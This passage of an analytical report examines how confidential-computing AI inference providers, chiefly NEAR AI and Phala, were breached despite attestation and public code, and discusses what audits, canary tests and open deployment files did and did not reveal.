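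The fifth premise failed here. NEAR AI did not blame the hardware, and wrote in its report that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Attestation probably gave users no warning either. A measurement records software as the machine loads it, so code injected into a running engine normally changes no register, and a client that checked the server during the attack would probably have received the expected values.

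The measurement worked as intended, since the deployment file was public and anyone could see that it set no password. teemoon's reviewers noted in August that the administrative functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy separated those functions from the internet. They didn't notice that one function could run code, or that a fault in the proxy let outside requests through. In its account of the incident, teemoon concludes that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain".

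Other researchers had published warnings about SGLang that year. Orca Security found three flaws in how SGLang handles incoming data and reported them through CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software faults. Two of them let an attacker run code on servers that exposed certain features to the network. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, describes another SGLang weakness that let a remote attacker copy a model's weights if the operator had set no access keys. The entry dates from 30 July, more than three months before the attack. These were different flaws, but they gave reviewers good reason to treat any unprotected SGLang function as dangerous.

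### Phala

The evidence about Phala, which sells only inference inside TEEs, came from a test that needed no access to code. HD Moore, a security researcher, sent prompts containing fake secrets, called canaries, to many AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. A canary has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it shows that somebody obtained the prompt. An unused canary proves little, because a thief may ignore it or an operator may store it and never look. According to Miller, the OpenRouter service, which passes customers' requests to many providers, disconnected three of them after the campaign, and Phala was apparently one.

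Miller reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE, according to Miller, who links to Phala's incident report. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

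Which premise failed depends on what the mode bypassed. If it turned off the hardware protection, or the check that a protected machine was answering, then the first premise or the unstated one that goes with it failed. If the TEE was working but passed readable prompts to software outside it, the second premise failed. In either case, Phala's code could have had no bugs and still failed to protect users, because the running configuration differed from the reviewed one.

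Clients could in principle have refused such a server, but most of Phala's customers probably never checked. OpenRouter sent most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November, and none after then. A customer who sends an ordinary request to a routing service has no direct connection to the machine that answers, so Phala's claim to run inference in TEEs was useful to those customers only if the router verified the attestation report or passed it on for them to check.

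Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier incident that affected the controls around the TEE. On 1 June an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud management service to change other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes and emailed the affected customers. On dstack, changing a deployment file changes the compose hash, so if the attacker changed such a file, clients that required the original hash would have rejected the altered machine. Customers who didn't check the hash had to rely on Phala to tell them about the change.

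### Whether public code helped

The incidents support opposite conclusions about public code and attestation. In favour of openness, outsiders found several of the problems. Orca Security reported dangerous flaws in SGLang before the November attack, and KTibow found the weakness at Venice without the company's help. teemoon identified the missing password at NEAR AI about three months before the break-in. After the attack, Miller could identify the exact settings involved and the change NEAR AI made in response. If NEAR AI had kept its deployment files private, outsiders would have had to rely on its own account of the cause.

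The case against openness is that users may take it as proof that somebody has checked the code. A customer of NEAR AI in October could have seen a valid attestation report, public source and a published review of every image, and reasonably concluded that the service was safe. The reviews recorded a serious weakness, but it was still unfixed at the time of the attack. Venice's customers had four reviews to reassure them. Attackers can read public code too, and Miller describes inference providers as the focus of a recent wave of exploits that used AI. It isn't known whether the NEAR AI attacker learned anything from the published files.

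Miller also notes that TEE providers are overrepresented among the companies that OpenRouter disconnected, given how little traffic they carry. OpenRouter disconnected only three companies, so this is almost no evidence of whether TEE providers are less secure than others.

Public code helped reviewers find the weaknesses in these cases, but nobody was obliged to fix them, so it helped less than customers may have assumed. A more useful record would state who reviewed each release, how much time they spent, which parts they left out and which findings remained open. teemoon published much of this for NEAR AI, but attestation clients compare only hashes. If the client had also checked for unresolved findings, it could have rejected NEAR AI's servers in August because of the missing password.
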